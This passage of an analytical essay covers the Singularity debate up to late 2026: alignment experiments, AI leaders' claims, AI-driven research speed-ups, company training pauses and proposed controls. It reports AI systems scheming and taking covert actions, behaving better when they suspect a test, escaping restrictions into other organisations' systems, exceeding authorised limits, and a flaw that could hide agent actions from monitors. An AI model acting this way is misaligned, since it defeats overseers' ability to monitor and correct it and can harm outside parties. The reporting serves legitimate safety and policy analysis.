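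MIRI's interest in human enhancement predates its call for a halt. A comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quotes a December 2002 message in which Yudkowsky said he would like research organisations to pursue human enhancement. He offered to contribute his ideas if someone would spend at least $100 million a year and solve the legal problems. He wrote that nobody was paying for this and computers kept improving, so the institute worked on AI.

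A halt would remove that time pressure, but it would have to last into the 2050s for any children selected as embryos to be old enough to help with the research. Meanwhile, computers and algorithms would keep improving, making illegal projects cheaper and harder to find.

### Wood's case that the date and the outcome are both open

The futurist David Wood takes a position between MIRI's call for a halt and Kurzweil's confidence. In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, he lists mistakes that enthusiasts make, including "timescale determinism", the belief that the Singularity will arrive on a particular schedule, and "outcome determinism", the belief that it is bound to turn out a particular way. He also criticises enthusiasts who hype the subject, dismiss its risks or oppose all regulation.

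Wood thinks critics use these mistakes as an excuse to dismiss the Singularity altogether, some because they fear humanity being replaced. The mistakes don't refute the idea, since human-level AI could transform the world even if nobody can predict the year. His explanation of the critics' motives is much weaker, because a frightened person can still have a good argument, and the hope of living forever could bias an enthusiast just as easily.

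His alternative is a set of 21 guidelines called the Singularity Principles. Developers are supposed to question whether a product is desirable at all, involve people with different perspectives, reject systems that nobody can understand, and keep humans in charge of oversight. Another principle is to halt development if developers don't follow the others. Unlike Yudkowsky's original plan, the guidelines don't depend on one group winning a race, and people can apply them to the AI that exists now.

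The plan's weak point is enforcement. A company that follows the principles while its rivals ignore them may fall behind, so governments would have to apply the rules to everyone. That is easier than enforcing a worldwide ban, because most projects could continue. But stopping a project that breaks the rules would require much the same inspection powers as MIRI's halt.

### What recent experiments show about values and stable goals

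Today's AI learns about human values from text, which makes specifying them look easier than it did in 2004. Yudkowsky worried that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Current language models can explain why nobody would want that. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long "constitution" for its Claude models. It uses ordinary English, rather than a list of hundreds of drives, to describe the values Anthropic wants the models to have, and it relies more on judgement than on fixed rules.

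But an AI can understand human values without acting on them. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A small amount of training had changed the model's behaviour without removing its knowledge of what people consider good.

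The result also gives some reason for hope, because if a little bad training can make a model worse in general, a little good training might make it better, and developers wouldn't have to cover every situation separately. But the experiment also shows that a model's values can depend on details its trainers may not notice. It can't show whether those values would still be acceptable in a superintelligence, or whether everyone's values can be combined.

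The most relevant experiment on stable goals showed that one model's traits can pass to another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points.

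So an AI could pass its goals to a successor without anyone intending it, and filtering the training data might not prevent this. The transfer would help if the goals were good, but it could also spread an undetected fault. The experiment also suggests that the transfer may fail when the successor has a different design, as it probably would after a major self-improvement.

Developers have had some success in making models more honest about what they are doing. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models to consider a set of rules against deception before acting. In their tests, OpenAI's o3 took hidden actions against those rules 13 per cent of the time before the training and 0.4 per cent afterward. At the lower rate, a model that faced 1,000 independent situations of this kind would still have only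 about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding any violation.

The models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made them behave better. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. None of these experiments let an AI redesign itself repeatedly, so they are only indirect evidence of whether its goals would survive. A more direct test would have a model train its own successor for several generations, while researchers checked each new model in situations it couldn't recognise as tests.

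## The claims of 2026 that the Singularity has begun, and the attempts to slow it

In 2026 several people who run AI companies announced that the Singularity had begun or was close. Within months, some of the same companies asked for AI development to slow down. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are one way to check the announcements. The attempts to slow development test whether anyone can steer the change once it seems near.

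### What the four speakers meant

Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gives the dates and wording of the first three announcements in the table. Clark published the text of the fourth himself in *Import AI 477* (2026).

| Speaker | Position | Date | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | 20 May | "in the foothills of the singularity" |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | 22 July | "We are in the Singularity" |
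| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | 25 July | "now, like, in the singularity" |
| Jack Clark | Co-founder of Anthropic | 17 October | "The singularity is here" |

Hassabis made the most cautious claim. He called today's AI agents a dress rehearsal, so he thinks the event is still to come. Musk's post contained no explanation, and Marcus points out that Musk had been saying much the same thing since at least 2017.

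Altman made his remark on a podcast. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) connects it with his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which argues that humanity has already passed the event horizon and that change will come gradually as AI takes on more research and coding. In the essay, Altman described only a "larval version" of self-improvement, which he said wasn't the same as an AI updating its own code with no human help.

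Clark made the most detailed claim. Speaking to economists and bankers at the IMF's annual meeting in Bangkok, he used "singularity" to mean a period when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. As evidence, he said that AI had helped solve long-standing mathematical problems, had largely designed some of the drugs now in trials, and could increasingly operate laboratory equipment by itself. He also said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He contrasted this with the past half century, in which most countries employed more and more researchers but got less from each one.

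These examples show that AI can contribute to research, but they don't measure how fast science as a whole is moving. Clark expected the speed-up in science "in the coming years", so by his own definition he was partly forecasting the Singularity while announcing that it had arrived.

He also cited a scenario from Anthropic's economists in which the US economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, 2026). That is an increase of 43 per cent in four years, or about 9.4 per cent a year. Growth that fast would be extraordinary for a rich country, but the economy would still take almost eight years to double. The economists treat this as an extreme case, and it falls far short of Solomonoff's infinitely many doublings in four years.

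All four men lead companies that sell AI, and those companies look more valuable if the Singularity has begun. Anthropic first sold shares to the public a month after Clark's lecture and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Clark acknowledged that he both narrates what is happening in AI and helps cause it.

Commercial interest can also lead people to play down the Singularity. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use and would lose orders in a slowdown. In March Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that human-level AI had effectively arrived, but he later dismissed discussion of the Singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Neither interest shows who is right, so it is better to judge the claims on the evidence.

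### What the critics replied

Most critics compared the announcements with Good's intelligence explosion and found that it hadn't happened. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed it had. He noted that Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said rapid progress is not in itself the Singularity.

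Marcus tried several definitions. For Good's, he listed ten things that an AI as good as the best people should be able to do, and counted no more than two that AI could manage in July. More capable models have come out since, so the count may now be higher. He also denied that technology has escaped human control, which is another of the definitions, because people can still turn the systems off. The companies' decisions later in the year to stop training support him on this, at least for systems on their own computers.

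Over the summer and autumn, AI agents from several developers got past their restrictions and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Barrat agreed with Altman and cited one of these incidents as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Marcus thought ordinary precautions would have prevented the same incident. If so, the incident is evidence of carelessness more than of an unstoppable machine, although careless developers are also a reason to worry about stronger systems.

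Bostrom compared the Singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon can never return, but notices nothing unusual while crossing. If the comparison holds, neither Altman nor his critics can tell from experience whether people have crossed it. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement. He thought today's AI couldn't keep learning, so that using it is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

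Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney objected to the whole comparison between people and machines. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so in their view no single scale can rank both. This is a good objection to announcing a date on which AI overtakes people. It is a weaker objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which requires AI to be very good at designing AI but could start while AI was still bad at other tasks.

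Much of the disagreement is about what people mean by the Singularity. Altman and Clark describe something close to what Yudkowsky called Accelerating Change, in which progress keeps getting faster without a single break. Russell, Yampolskiy and Marcus ask whether a machine is now improving itself without people. Clark could be right about faster science even if the critics are right that no intelligence explosion has begun. The two claims are connected in AI research, where faster progress could produce better AI that speeds up the research further.

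### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so an outside check would be valuable. The company also found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress due to AI.

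These two findings are compatible, because speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s).

If the 26 per cent of the work that Claude leads took no time at all, the other 74 per cent would still take as long as before, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to take over at least half of the work. This calculation probably understates the benefit, since AI also helps with work that people lead. But it leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for chips, which AI doesn't shorten in the same way.

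The same arithmetic applies to code. Shivam reports Anthropic's statement that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its products. If programming used to take 40 per cent of a researcher's time and became ten times as fast, the researcher would do the whole job about 1.6 times as fast. Ten times as much code would also bring less than ten times as much progress, because some of that code wouldn't have been worth a person's time.

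AI has done much better than people on some narrow research tasks. In an internal test of speeding up training code, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster on average, compared with about four times for a skilled person. In another experiment, two researchers spent about a week on an open problem in AI safety and closed 23 per cent of the gap between a starting method and the best possible result, while Claude agents closed 97 per cent. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic said its models were still much worse than people at choosing goals. It described self-improvement without human guidance as "not inevitable".

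Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI is not yet self-sustaining. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, each improvement still triggers fewer than one further improvement on average, so the loop speeds up research but can't run away. Naam's reading of OpenAI's data also suggests this, since he found that AI there still completes only short parts of the research process.

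The frequency of new models is weak evidence for Altman and Musk's claims. According to Forbes figures that Shivam cites, Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's next leading model came 186 days later, and the one after that came 73 days later. Each gap was about 0.4 times as long as the one before. If that pattern had continued, infinitely many models would have come out within about the next 50 days. Instead, the gaps in 2026 averaged about 60 days, as you would expect if the company had found a convenient schedule. Companies can also call a small improvement a new model.

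The loop may not stay weak. Claude's share rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, which is at least 4.7 doublings, and one more would take it past half. Progress could slow, because AI has probably taken over the easiest work first and choosing what to study may be the hardest part. The August figures are several months old, and *AI 2027* has moved its dates earlier since then. The evidence supports the conclusion that an intelligence explosion had not begun by the summer of 2026, but it doesn't justify much confidence about the summer of 2027.

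### The employees' letter and Amodei's first essay

In late July, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked governments to prepare measures to slow advanced AI, in case automated research began to build on itself faster than institutions could follow. They did not yet ask governments to use those measures. One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, called the problem a failure of coordination, in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

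Nobody has to act on the letter, and its signatories have little power over their employers except to quit. The letter is mainly valuable as evidence for Vinge's argument that competition defeats any attempt to hold the technology back, since more than a thousand of the competitors' own staff described the same problem and asked someone outside the companies to intervene. Four months later, the head of Anthropic was still asking Congress to create the power to do so.

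That request came from Dario Amodei, who had published his first essay on the subject on 12 September. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and Musk supported the idea. The most definite result was Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI said it would match that promise, which only the companies themselves can enforce at present.

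### What the pauses changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work without any law requiring it, so Gao's claim that nobody will stop alone was too strong.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced in August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | At most 11 days, until 1 October |
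| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in September |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which a model in training got limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then cut off internet access for training and tasked teams of AI agents with breaking out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown security flaws, including one in a data-compression tool used across the web, and OpenAI fixed the flaws in its defences before training resumed.

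The pause had a practical result, but OpenAI alone decided when its defences were good enough. Earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but neither evaluator had checked the repairs.

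The shelved release was a different kind of restraint. According to the Wall Street Journal, GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Holding back a product protects the public from it but doesn't by itself stop the company from using the model to develop the next one, and that internal use matters more for an intelligence explosion than sales do.

Anthropic's delay applies to pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted the next generation to meet a higher standard of safety than the company could then guarantee. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and monitoring work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal security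 weaknesses and moved sensitive training to isolated computers.

Smaller experiments continued during the delay and will make up for part of it. Still, METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 89 days, so six weeks is about half a doubling. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company with a lead of months can stop for weeks by itself, but a voluntary pause of a year would probably hand the lead to someone else.

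### Two proposals for a speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, proposing to turn some of this restraint into law. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes one rule that Anthropic will try out now. After training a model that advances the state of the art, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei asked Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Regulators could extend the wait, and some safety research would be exempt.

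A 14-day wait makes little difference today. If a company releases a new model every 60 days, the wait lengthens the cycle by less than a quarter. It would matter far more in an intelligence explosion, because the wait would stay the same length while development sped up. UA.News reports that Amodei compared the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

The formula for the length of the transition gives a rough idea of the effect. Take r = 1.5 and a first doubling of software quality that lasts one month, and suppose that each doubling needs a new model and that no other research gets done during the wait:

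| Wait after each new model | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 months |
| 14 days | 9 months |
| 60 days | 24 months |
| 90 days | 34 months |

These figures overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, and a company might get several doublings from one model by improving the software around it. They also assume that everyone obeys. If only one company waits, it falls further behind with every round.

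Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal hours later. They want to limit how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and to raise that limit as safety methods improve. To move up a level, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough for the new level's risks. The first requirement would be monitoring, meaning that people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI said it would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control by building it.

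The level is hard to measure. According to the longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate the number differently, which makes comparisons hard. Later training can also make a model much better at planning or breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit and still build something dangerous.

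The two proposals also differ in who would enforce them. Amodei wants risk assessments before each training run, audits by the government or by licensed organisations, and a regulator that can block or halt a model. Altman and Brockman did not say what role the government would have or how a company that broke the rules would be penalised. Neither company asked for the indefinite worldwide halt that MIRI wants. Amodei's plan was still a proposal at the end of November, though The Business Times said large Democratic gains in the midterm elections had made safety laws more likely.

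### The case against slowing down

President Trump objects mainly that new rules could make the United States lose its lead. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI almost entirely good but said that people had to be careful with the bad parts, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He opposed any "globalist" regulation that would control or stifle it. The worry about losing the lead is reasonable, because a rule that binds only American companies does not slow Chinese ones. Amodei partly accepts this. He supports three bills to tighten export controls on advanced technology such as AI chips, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up during an American delay.

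Slowing down would also delay AI's benefits, a drawback that supporters of a slowdown tend to mention less often. If AI is about to speed up medicine, as Clark expects, a year's delay postpones the resulting treatments by up to a year, and some people will die who would have lived. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the outcome, the same trade-off as in Bostrom's argument about the order of inventions. Anyone who thinks the danger is small, or that a delay wouldn't reduce it, has good reason to oppose one.

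Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. That delay, like the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, shows that companies can act on problems they find without waiting for rivals or for Congress. But all these delays were short enough for the companies to tolerate, so they don't show what a company would do if making a model safe took two years and a rival were two months behind.

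Others suspect that the leading companies want rules for their own benefit. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that a slowdown would help the laboratories financially, because each new model costs much more than the last. UA.News notes that Amodei's rules are meant only for companies with the most powerful models, but that he doesn't say what the threshold would be. The rules could burden start-ups and developers of open models if the threshold is low, but would fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest rivals if it is high.

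The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this explanation. He argues that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, and that business loses influence as an issue becomes politically important. The debate about AI is very public and much of the public distrusts the industry, so Anthropic is less likely to be able to write its own rules, though a draft bill it had promoted in Congress caused an argument when it became public in October. Critics can still judge the proposals on their content. A long wait before using a new model would hold back the leading companies most, since they have the new models.

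Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law, because rivals who jointly restrict what they produce can look like a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. This risk is a reason to prefer a law to a private agreement, since a law would bind every company and wouldn't depend on their trusting each other.

### The White House accord

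The administration chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that Trump ordered the government the same day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The accord is therefore about advanced AI in general, including existing models, rather than specifically about minds that far exceed people.

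Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor then tests the same controls, and a committee of independent board members makes sure the company fixes any problems. Outside auditors are the most useful part, because they don't depend on a project's success the way its managers do. But the accord doesn't say what they must test or who they should be.

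The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties, and no agency supervises it. A company's board could enforce it internally, and the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act if a company lied to the public about its audits. The commission is already investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors.

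The accord had no deadlines for its first two months. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on some on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. A published audit that found a serious fault, followed by a visible repair, would be good evidence that the system works, and much stronger evidence than hiring an auditor on time.

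The accord doesn't limit how fast a company may improve its models, but it could slow a company down indirectly if an auditor found a problem and the board held up training until engineers had solved it. The administration may go further. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. A new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February.

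### The talks between the United States and China

An American law can't bind Chinese developers, so slowing AI worldwide would need at least the American and Chinese governments to cooperate. In late September they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical, but the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI".

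Explaining the American aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped that talking would prevent misunderstandings. For example, if an AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick and credible warning from Washington could keep Beijing from treating it as an act of war.

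Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Neither country can inspect the other's military software to check whether it keeps the agreement. The agreement also doesn't cover civilian research, where an intelligence explosion would most likely begin.

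The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the meeting. Days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China had threatened countermeasures. Those restrictions could slow Chinese AI more than anything the two leaders agreed on. They may also make China less willing to accept a joint limit, because a country that is behind has little reason to agree to a pause that would keep it behind.
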